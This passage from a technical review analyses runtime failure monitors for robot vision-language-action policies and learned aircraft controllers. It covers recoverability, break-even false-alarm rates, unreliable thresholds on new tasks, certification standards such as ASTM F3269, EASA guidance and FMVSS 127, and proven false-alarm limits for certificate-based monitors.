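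The comparison is fair only if a restored state matches the original. In 3,000 check runs with the same random numbers, the arm's joints followed the recorded path exactly. Another check found mismatched images in tasks with sensor noise, so the researchers corrected the mismatch and repeated those restarts.

### The last point at which recovery is possible

Let *Q*(*t*, *a*) be the estimated chance that action *a*, taken at step *t*, completes the task in the remaining time. The last recoverable point is the largest *t* for which

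max over *a* of *Q*(*t*, *a*) ≥ 0.5.

The estimate of *Q* is deliberately cautious. To reach 0.5, at least three of four restarts must succeed, or ten of 16.

The formula takes the best available action, so adding an action can only move the recoverable point later or leave it unchanged. For OpenVLA-OFT on the altered tasks, 14 of the 66 failed runs had a recoverable point when the model could only continue, and 34 had one when scripted recovery was also allowed. The other 32 had none at any saved state, so no alarm could have rescued them with these two actions.

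| Condition | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by scripted recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, smaller movement errors | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, larger movement errors | 87 | 51 | 41 |

The script helped in the first condition and made things worse in the last two. It uses up to 30 of the remaining steps and may release an object the arm was holding well, so it is a poor choice when the model would probably have recovered without it.

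Runs were recoverable by continuing only because of the small random errors. Without those errors, continuing repeated the original failure every time, but scripted recovery still produced a recoverable point in 31 of the 61 failures that the researchers could replay exactly.

For OpenVLA-OFT on the altered tasks, the median last step from which the arm could still recover was step 44 if it simply continued and step 64 with scripted recovery. When the arm later dropped an object, it typically did so 34 steps after the last point at which continuing could still succeed. A monitor that intervenes only after a visible mistake may therefore be too late.

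The time limit also affects whether a failure counts as recoverable. In an earlier version of the π0.5 experiment, giving each restart a fresh time limit changed the classification of 29 of 55 failures.

*PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) studies the same limit for a robot that lifts parts on a carrier that holds them only by friction. The paper looks for the latest useful moment to intervene, using a monitor that checks whether a part is starting to move relative to the carrier.

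### Alarms after the last recoverable point

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested four types of monitor. The first raises an alarm when the arm stalls for too long, with its hand moving less than a centimetre between successive checks. The second checks for jerky commands. The third, used only with π0.5, compares several movements that the model generates for the same moment. The fourth is a version of SAFE, which uses the model's internal activations.

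In failed runs that had both an alarm and a point from which the run could be recovered and continued, every monitor was late more than half the time, raising its alarm after that point.

This sounds worse than it is, because an alarm at a random time also came too late in about 73% of recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures. If a 220-step run stops being recoverable at step 60, an alarm in any of the remaining 160 steps is too late. On the altered tasks, the timing of the SAFE-style monitor's alarms was within the range expected from random alarms.

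In another simulator, monitors caught few failures early in a run. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a simple readout of a model's activations to estimate how much of the task remains. Their monitor raises an alarm when the arm falls too far behind the usual schedule. With false alarms held to 5%, it had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the run, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. A version of SAFE with a memory of earlier steps had caught 11%, 37% and 72% at the same points. RESCUE's median recoverable points of 44 and 64 steps are only 20% and 29% of the way through a run.

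Training a monitor only on the part of each failed run before the failure may improve early detection. In four of six tests on new tasks, a monitor trained this way in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had the best early-detection score of those compared.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

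An alarm that comes too late to rescue a run can still save time, because the robot can reset immediately instead of continuing until step 220. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the monitor also resets good runs.

The cost model measures cost in resets. Each time step costs *c*, chosen so that the median successful run costs 0.1 resets. For OpenVLA-OFT that run takes 97 steps, so *c* is 0.1/97, or about 0.00103. A failed run costs its time plus one reset, after which the robot tries again. *C* is the average cost of completing a task without interventions, including failed attempts. Here it is 0.2972.

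Suppose a monitor stops a failing run at step *t*_d instead of letting it last until *T*_f. The run would have ended in a reset anyway, so the alarm saves only the time in between:

*c*(*T*_f − *t*_d).

A false alarm at step *t*_fa stops a run that would have succeeded at step *T*_s. The robot now needs a reset and has to complete a task from scratch, although it saves the rest of the current run. The extra cost is

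1 + *C* − *c*(*T*_s − *t*_fa).

Let *p* be the share of runs that fail, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The monitor breaks even when the savings equal the extra cost:

*pdc*(*T*_f − *t*_d) = (1 − *p*)*f*[1 + *C* − *c*(*T*_s − *t*_fa)].

This is the earlier condition for lowering total harm, with harm measured in lost time and resets. Solving for *f* gives the break-even rate:

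*f*\* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × *dc*(*T*_f − *t*_d) / [1 + *C* − *c*(*T*_s − *t*_fa)].

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked out how many false alarms are tolerable for the monitor that checks for progress. OpenVLA-OFT failed on 13.72% of the altered tasks. The monitor caught 87.9% of these failures, at step 133 on average. Its false alarms came at step 61.9 on average, in runs that would have finished at step 116.

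- The ratio of failed to good runs is 0.1372/0.8628 = 0.159.
- Each caught fault saves 87 steps, which cost 0.0897 resets.
- Each false alarm adds 1 + 0.2972 − 0.0558 = 1.2414 resets.
- The break-even rate is 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.0897/1.2414 = 1.01%.

The monitor's threshold was meant to give 5% false alarms, and the actual rate on new runs was 7.25%. Applying the measured rates to all 481 runs gives these approximate counts:

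| Outcome | Runs | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fault caught | 58 | 5 resets saved |
| Fault missed | 8 | None |
| False alarm | 30 | 37 resets added |
| Correct non-intervention | 385 | None |

The net loss is 32 resets over 385 completed tasks. This agrees with the published figure of 0.0835 resets per completed task (95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.139), which is 28% more than with no interventions.

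About 66% of the alarms are real, which would be respectable in most of the earlier cases. But one false alarm does as much harm as catching 14 faults prevents, so about 93% of the alarms would have to be real for the interventions to break even. The results for π0.5 are similar, with a break-even false-alarm rate of 0.45% and an actual rate of 7.04%.

All of these counts belong in the unfamiliar half of the eight-cell table because the tasks had been altered. The original tasks produced only three failures, too few to learn much about detection from the familiar half.

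A detector that caught every failure at the first step would save all 220 steps per failure, but that time is worth only 0.227 resets. False alarms would cancel that saving at a rate of 2.8% to 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% with π0.5, depending on which good runs the detector stopped and when. A 5% target, which is common in this field, is therefore too high even for this detector.

The result depends on how much weight time gets relative to resets, which the researchers chose themselves. If a typical successful run counts as half a reset instead of a tenth, the break-even rate rises to about 4%, but using the monitor is still worse by the equivalent of 0.0551 resets per completed task.

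### Good detection scores without lower costs

The researchers then compared their cost calculation with the usual ways of scoring monitors. They used 15 combinations of a monitor and a test condition, and five scores for detection and timing. Three of the scores were versions of the AUROC, for the whole run or only its early part. A fourth was the share of alarms that came before the last recoverable point.

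The fifth score, from *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026), combines alarm precision with the fraction of the run that passes before the alarm. It counts a missed failure as detected at the end of the run. Nobody has to label the moment of failure, which Seligmann and colleagues consider arbitrary when a robot may retry. But the score doesn't account for the burden of a reset or the chance of a rescue.

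A monitor passed a test if the 95% confidence interval for its result lay entirely on the better side of a reference, such as random guessing. Monitors passed 61 of the 75 tests that used the five scores, but none of the 15 that used the cost calculation, where the reference was never intervening.

A monitor fails the test even if its interval includes zero, so the lack of approvals does not mean that all 15 monitors were shown to do harm. The 75 verdicts are also not independent, because they come from related scores on overlapping data. Still, someone who chose a monitor by its detection scores would usually have approved one with no demonstrated benefit.

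The result also depends on what the monitors are compared with. Against random alarms at the same rate, the monitors were approved in 5 of 15 verdicts. However, a version of the progress monitor with its score deliberately reversed also beat random alarms in all four conditions where the researchers tested it.

A simple clock that stopped any unfinished OpenVLA-OFT run at step 168, using no information about the arm, did surprisingly well. It required only 0.0038 more resets per task than never intervening. Such clocks also passed 14 of 20 detection and timing verdicts.

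One reason is that run length reveals whether a run failed. Every failure in the study lasted exactly 220 steps, while successful runs ended as soon as the task was complete. A score that only counts steps therefore separates failures from successes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. The progress monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when the researchers looked only at the early part of each task.

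Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) had warned about this in *SAFE*, which used tasks from the same family. For their main simulated comparison, they cut every run of a task to the length of that task's shortest run.

AI agents that work with text show a similar gap between predicting failures and preventing them. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) calculated that even perfect failure prediction would improve results by at most 4 to 8 percentage points, because interrupting an agent can derail work that was going well.

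### Thresholds that do not carry over to new tasks

SAFE learns from the activations of successful and failed runs and produces a failure score at each step. Gu and colleagues set its threshold, which varies over the run, using successful runs only. For a 5% false-alarm target, 95% of successful runs should never cross the threshold. This guarantee holds only if new runs are like those used to set the threshold. On new tasks, false alarms exceeded the target in three of their five sets of tests.

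The SAFE-style monitor in RESCUE missed its false-alarm target by much more. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the threshold for 5% false alarms, but the rate averaged 26.5% on unseen tasks. Acting on those alarms required about 0.5 more resets per completed task than ignoring them. The monitor ranked failures well, but it also gave high scores to good runs on the new tasks.

The other monitors were not tested this way. Their thresholds came from different runs of the same basic tasks, so the progress monitor's 7.25% could be higher on new tasks.

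Podolinsky and colleagues tried to make thresholds more reliable by requiring both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught in time. If no threshold meets both requirements, the method doesn't give one. Depending on the target, this happened in 4 to 7 of 14 tests. When the method gave a threshold, the false-alarm rate on new tasks stayed within the target in 40% to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for older methods.

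Those targets ranged from 10% to 50%, far above what RESCUE's cost model allows for a reset. The method's lower limit for alarm precision was between 58% and 71%. That may be enough to justify a brief correction, but it is well below the 93% calculated for the progress monitor.

Monitors can also perform worse on hardware than in simulation. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports false alarms in 3% of successful runs in simulation and 13% on a physical robot, though the robot tests included only eight successful attempts per task. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested monitors on a real arm doing tasks the monitors had not seen. Their progress readout had an AUROC of 0.81, while two versions of SAFE had 0.60 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

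### More failures and cheaper interventions

In RESCUE, monitors helped in some conditions where the robot failed often. In three of six tests with random errors added to OpenVLA-OFT's movements, the SAFE-style monitor did better than never intervening. The largest gain was 0.043 resets per completed task, in a condition where 34% of runs failed.

This is because the break-even formula contains the ratio *p*/(1 − *p*), which rises from 0.16 to 0.52 when the share of failures, *p*, goes from 14% to 34%. With 58% failures, a detector that caught every failure immediately would break even at a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The progress monitor's rate there was 9.7%, but it still lost 0.26 resets per task because it missed some failures and caught others late.

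Scripted recovery carries a smaller penalty than a reset, and using it instead cut the losses by a factor of 3 to 13. On the ordinary altered tasks, however, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening. When thresholds were chosen to minimise losses directly, the chosen threshold raised no alarms on the test runs in five of eight cases.

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) describes an even milder intervention. Its monitor predicts how the scene should look if the planned movements work and compares the prediction with the camera images. If the two differ too much, the model rewrites the rest of its current plan while the arm keeps moving. The monitor intervened in 4.8% of undisturbed runs, and the harm rate was 2.1% for runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

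In a separate test without artificial disturbances, the repairs raised the success rate from 61.4% to 68.9%. More than a third of those runs failed without the monitor, so it had many more failures to prevent than RESCUE's monitors did. Liu and colleagues also measured rescue and harm by restoring the simulator to its state at the alarm, but they compared success rates without accounting for time or resets.

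### What a costly accident would change

RESCUE's break-even rates are low because the failures involved only waste time. Preventing a robot from spilling boiling water or hitting a person would justify more false alarms.

Suppose each failure that runs its course does extra damage worth *D* resets, and an alarm prevents that damage. Each caught fault now saves 0.0897 + *D*. A false alarm also becomes more expensive, because the robot must try again and may fail on the new attempt, which adds 0.159*D* on average. For the progress monitor, the break-even rate becomes

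*f*\* = 0.159 × 0.879 × (0.0897 + *D*)/(1.2414 + 0.159*D*).

| Damage per failure, in resets | Affordable false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.6 | 7.2% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 50% |

Damage equivalent to only 0.6 resets would therefore justify the monitor's actual false-alarm rate of 7.25%, assuming every alarm comes before the damage. If only half of the alarms do, the damage would have to be equivalent to about 1.3 resets.

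The simulation cannot supply a value for *D*, because all 262 failures were timeouts and the cost model leaves out broken equipment and injuries. It also treats each new attempt as a random draw from all the tasks, whereas a real robot would often face the same awkward camera angle after a reset and might well fail again.

A monitor is not sufficient protection just because its intervention can tolerate a high rate of false alarms. Seligmann and colleagues tested their monitor on six real-robot tasks and warn that it must not be the only safeguard around people, since it can miss errors the robot makes with high confidence.

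## Certification: what the rules ask of a monitor and what tests can show

Aviation authorities must approve an aircraft's systems before the aircraft enters service, and US carmakers must certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. In both cases, a monitor can supply part of the evidence if engineers can show that the monitor works.

### The standard for run-time assurance

In 2017, ASTM published the first edition of F3269, its standard on run-time assurance for uncrewed aircraft. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes the draft of a second edition. The draft uses the term "complex function" for a part that engineers cannot fully verify, such as a learned component. Its design is a version of the Simplex architecture, with a monitor, a switch and a fallback called a recovery function. The monitor intervenes when the behaviour of the complex function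 or of the whole aircraft crosses a trigger threshold. An input manager checks the data that these parts use.

Engineers must develop all the trusted parts to the assurance level that the complex function's task requires. If the task needs level A, the strictest in aviation, so do the monitor, the switch and the fallback. The fallback may perform less well than the learned component, but it must be safe everywhere the learned component operates.

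The draft also requires coverage, meaning that every operating point must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, engineers must develop it or prohibit operation there. For example, if a delivery drone's only fallback is a parachute and a parachute landing on a motorway could kill someone, the drone must not fly over the motorway. This restriction reduces service, but a count of false alarms doesn't include it because the flight never takes place.

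The trigger threshold must leave enough margin to detect the problem, switch to the fallback and recover. The only requirement Nagarajan and colleagues mention on needless activation is that designers prevent chattering, in which control passes rapidly back and forth between the complex function and the fallback. They give no maximum false-alarm rate, so a monitor could meet this requirement while needlessly ending every flight after one minute.

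### European guidance and a standard still in draft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its machine learning guidance in a concept paper. Cofer says the development process in an earlier version of the paper is similar to the one in a draft industry standard. Developers define the operational design domain (ODD), collect data that represent it, train the network, and look for unintended behaviour by checking three properties. Cofer gives the draft standard's version of these properties.

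Generalisation concerns inputs inside the ODD but between the training examples. If a runway detector was trained on approaches at 2° and 2.5° from the centreline, it should also work at 2.3°. Stability means that a small disturbance, such as slightly altered pixels in a training image, should not change the output much. Robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the ODD, such as an approach at 3.9° when the limit is 4°.

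These checks also matter for false alarms. A monitor for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that rejected the approach at 2.3° would reject an input on which the developer has to demonstrate good performance. Cofer lists OOD monitoring and run-time assurance as useful tools, alongside mathematical proofs about the network.

In 2023, Cofer thought that small networks with a few numerical inputs could meet these objectives even at level A, but that complex networks could not yet. Networks that process images are the main difficulty, and most monitors tested on aircraft and cars were built because of them.

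The European documents are at different stages:

- EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on 6 March 2024, and Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists a third as part of the work planned for 2024 to 2027.
- EASA published its first proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents them as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.
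- The industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is the work of a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

The committee will cover reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, in a separate document due in June 2027. Boeing's network for avoiding other aircraft was trained this way, so how to certify that network may remain an open question even after ED-324 is finished.

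### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The automatic system that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016 entered service in 2014. It monitors a pilot rather than a network, but its designers still had to prevent needless interventions. NASA researchers later shared lessons from such systems with the ASTM group that wrote F3269. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* lists "Do Not Impede the Pilot" as a goal alongside avoiding collisions.

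Hobbs and colleagues report that the system's main requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a climb when no crash was imminent, would probably make pilots switch it off. A false alarm could then leave the pilot without the system's protection on later flights.

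The designers defined a needless activation by how much time was left before the manoeuvre could no longer clear the ground. With no time left, the aircraft would just scrape the terrain. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started to recover when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. They then rated the timing of each recovery and their own anxiety. The designers used these results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An activation with less time left did not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

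In a dive that loses 100 metres of height per second, the system may therefore act no more than about 150 metres above the last possible point. That margin has to cover position errors, errors in the terrain map and delays in the controls.

This definition lets testers classify an activation from the flight path alone, whereas most of the other tests depend on what would have happened without the activation. For example, an activation one second before the last possible moment is acceptable even if the pilot was about to pull up.

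Engineers could measure how late a network corrects itself in good runs and set the monitor to act after that, as long as the fallback would still have time to recover. If the network often corrects itself after the point where the fallback could still recover, no timing threshold will prevent both false alarms and missed faults.

The designers also designed the system not to activate during landing, during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a supporting system had failed. Each exclusion removes a source of false alarms or dangerous manoeuvres, but the system cannot prevent a collision under those conditions. For low flying, pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety margins, which gives them fewer nuisance activations but less protection.

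### Automatic braking and its two pass limits

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, limits both missed collisions and false braking. The monitored "component" is again a human, the driver. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. To limit false braking, the standard requires that the system not add 0.25 g or more of braking in the steel-plate and parked-car tests.

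A system that never brakes would fail the collision tests, and one that always brakes hard would fail the false-activation tests, but neither set of tests measures how often a system errs. Passing the false-activation tests shows only that the car did not brake hard for one steel plate and one pair of parked cars. Land Line's *NHTSA*, which also covers braking systems on heavy trucks, reports complaints of false braking caused by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a curve. Neither false-activation test in FMVSS 127 includes such a scene, and the standard does not apply to heavy trucks.

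The standard's future is uncertain. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued it in May 2024 and amended it that November. A carmakers' association challenged it in court in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 date remains in force unless the agency adopts the change.

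CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency found current systems struggle at high speeds and in low light, but that safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary. Carmakers could improve their results by making the systems brake more readily, but the two false-activation tests might not reveal any resulting increase in false braking at shadows or guardrails.

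### How many hours a low rate needs

Suppose that false alarms occur at random at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). As with the limit of 3/*n* for *n* driving runs, testers can rule out a rate of *r* with 95% confidence once this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln(20)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*.

The same calculation applies to missed faults or crashes.

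| Rate to rule out | Test hours with no event | Test hours with one event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 474,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

One aircraft flying nonstop would need 125 days for the first row and 34 years for the second. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying about eight hours a day, could complete the second in a year. The third row is the level that commercial aviation calls "extremely improbable", which nobody can demonstrate by flying. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) cite an even larger requirement of "hundreds of billions of hours" for verifying a controller by testing.

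A monitor's true rate also has to be far below the limit for the monitor to have a good chance of passing. If the rate is half the limit, the monitor has a 22% chance of getting through 3/*r* hours without an event. If the rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

Adding a monitor saves almost no testing time if testers wait for the network to fail by itself. Suppose the network fails once in 1,000 hours, and the complete system may have an unhandled failure no more than once in 100,000 hours. The monitor may then miss at most one fault in 100. To show this with 95% confidence, testers need 299 faults with no misses. Collecting that many faults takes about 299,000 hours, almost exactly as long as testing the complete system directly.

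Testers save time only by producing faults on purpose. A simulator could generate 299 faults in a day or two, and testers would then need far fewer hours to measure how often the network fails. The calculation is valid if the monitor misses the same share of natural faults as it does of artificial ones.

### Artificial faults and chosen conditions

That assumption is hard to check. Suppose testers give a taxiing monitor 100 faults from each of three causes, and it catches 99 of those caused by shadows, 95 caused by a dirty lens and 50 caused by missing runway markings. The overall detection rate is 81%, but that figure depends on the testers having used equal numbers of faults from each cause.

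| Cause | Detection rate | Share of faults at airport A | Share at airport B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows | 99% | 90% | 25% |
| Dirty lens | 95% | 9% | 25% |
| Missing markings | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| Overall detection rate | | 98% | 74% |

The monitor would let through 2% of faults at one airport and 26% at the other. Testing more artificial faults would make each row more precise, but to know which column applies, the operator needs records of how often each cause occurs in service. The table also leaves out any causes that nobody thought to include.

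The same is true of chosen weather or flight conditions, such as those in the German drone test.

### Monitors with a proven limit on false alarms

Two papers from October 2026 prove an upper limit on false alarms instead of estimating the rate from tests. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a barrier certificate, a function *B* that gives every state of a machine a danger score. The score is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average does not rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting score, so a robot that starts at *B* = 0.02 has at most a 2% chance.

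When engineers learn *B* from data, the score may start to rise on average in service, for example because the robot's motors behave differently from those in training. The monitor looks for this by betting against the certificate. It starts each run with a capital of 1. Before each step it chooses a stake λ, using only what it has already seen, and after the step it multiplies its capital by

1 + λ(*B*_new − *B*_old).

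If the score rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and the stake is 5, the capital grows by 10%. The stake may not exceed 1/*B*_old, so the capital never becomes negative. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can make the capital grow on average. The chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, by Ville's inequality. A monitor that raises its alarm at a capital of 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per run, however often it checks.

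Ordinary thresholds lack this property, as the EvoEye collision monitor's alarms on 84% of safe runs showed.

Cao and colleagues tested the limit on a simulated system whose certificate they knew to be valid. They ran 1,000 simulations of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. The table shows the alarm rate for the worst starting state, with a simple betting rule and with one that adapts to recent changes in the score.

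| Alarm threshold | Proven limit | Simple betting | Adaptive betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower early in the run | 13.6% | 11.4% | 3.5% |
| Constant | 5% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Higher early in the run | 5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A second system with a valid certificate produced no alarms.

The proof holds only if the monitor knows the machine's state at every step and the certificate and controller stay fixed during the run. The limit applies to each run separately, so a 5% limit allows an average of 50 false alarms over 1,000 runs. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 runs below 5%, engineers would have to raise the threshold from 20 to 20,000, and the monitor would take longer to detect a real problem.

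"False alarm" also has a narrower meaning here, because the limit covers alarms raised while the certificate is valid, not alarms on runs that would have ended safely. In one experiment, a disturbance made the certificate invalid but never pushed the system out of its safe region, and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs. These alarms were correct detections of an invalid certificate, but they all count as false alarms if the requirement is to stay in the safe region.

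Cao and colleagues also tried the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, one of the models from the RESCUE experiments. They added faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand, and the arm stopped at each alarm. Stopping reduced the number of runs in which the arm left its permitted workspace from 83 to 19, out of 180 faulty runs. The monitor raised an alarm in 137 of the faulty runs, so fewer than half of its alarms prevented an exit. It raised no alarms in the runs without a fault.

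This test used a lower threshold early in each run, which raised the proven limit to about 27% per run. The arm left the workspace in 19 runs, compared with 40 under a constant threshold and a 10% limit. Some exits happened within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor could gather enough evidence. With the protective stop, the arm completed its task in only 10 of the 180 runs, compared with 12 without it.

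In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) prove a similar limit on false alarms for a run of any length. They also weakened a simulated controller by 5%, which broke the certificate's condition at every step, but three versions of their monitor each raised an alarm in only 12 to 19 of 50 runs. When they weakened the controller by 20%, all three detected the problem in every run. Under their detection guarantee, halving the size of a violation roughly quadruples the number of observations needed. A proven limit on false alarms does not establish the detection rate, so testers still have to measure it.

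### Can a verified monitor make up for an unverified network?

Supporters of run-time assurance argue that a verified monitor and fallback can let an unverified network fly an aircraft. In *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) worked through a detailed example for NASA, an electric aircraft that takes off vertically and carries two control programs. One program is highly automated and has a low assurance level. The other is simpler and, like the monitor and the switch, has a high assurance level. They conclude that this arrangement can achieve equivalent safety and makes complex systems easier to certify.

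In this example the fallback is easy to verify because a highly trained pilot takes over much of the work. Peterson and colleagues expect operators to later use pilots with minimal training. The simple program could then no longer serve as the fallback, so engineers would need either a more capable fallback or enough evidence from the early years to trust the automated program itself.

Rowanhill and colleagues examine a neural network controller under the US military's airworthiness criteria. A filter changes any command from the network that would break a safety constraint. They argue that the filter lets engineers meet two criteria that would be impractical to meet by verifying the network directly. For the criterion on hazards caused by software, the argument covers only the hazards that the constraints describe. For example, a filter that keeps the aircraft above a minimum height provides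 no evidence that the network will not overheat an engine.

The filter also needs extensive evidence. Engineers have to justify their models of the vehicle and of disturbances such as wind, account for delays, derive the mathematics for each constraint, and show that the filter can satisfy all the constraints at once. Each step is a conventional engineering task, unlike explaining millions of network weights.

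The case is strongest when the monitor can measure danger independently. The fighter's system compares a predicted path with a terrain map, and the taxiing monitors can use GPS. But a runway detector's monitor often has only the image that the detector uses. If that monitor is itself a complex network, F3269 would require it to reach the assurance level of the detector's task, and it would have the same problems with generalisation, stability and robustness. A simpler monitor is easier to verify but may not work, as the runway study's check of four image properties showed.

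Critics who accept the safety proof can still object that the service will be unusable, because the proof holds for any network, including one so poor that the fallback is in control most of the time. The three runway monitors together rejected 39% of correct detections, and no proof about the fallback would reduce that figure. An operator therefore also needs evidence about the network's ordinary performance.

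Nagarajan and colleagues say that developers should be able to upgrade the complex function after certification with minimal changes to the approval, which is one of the main attractions of the approach. The safety argument may well survive an upgrade, but the rate of needless interventions depends on how the new network behaves. An airline would have to measure that rate again after each retraining, which weakens this advantage.
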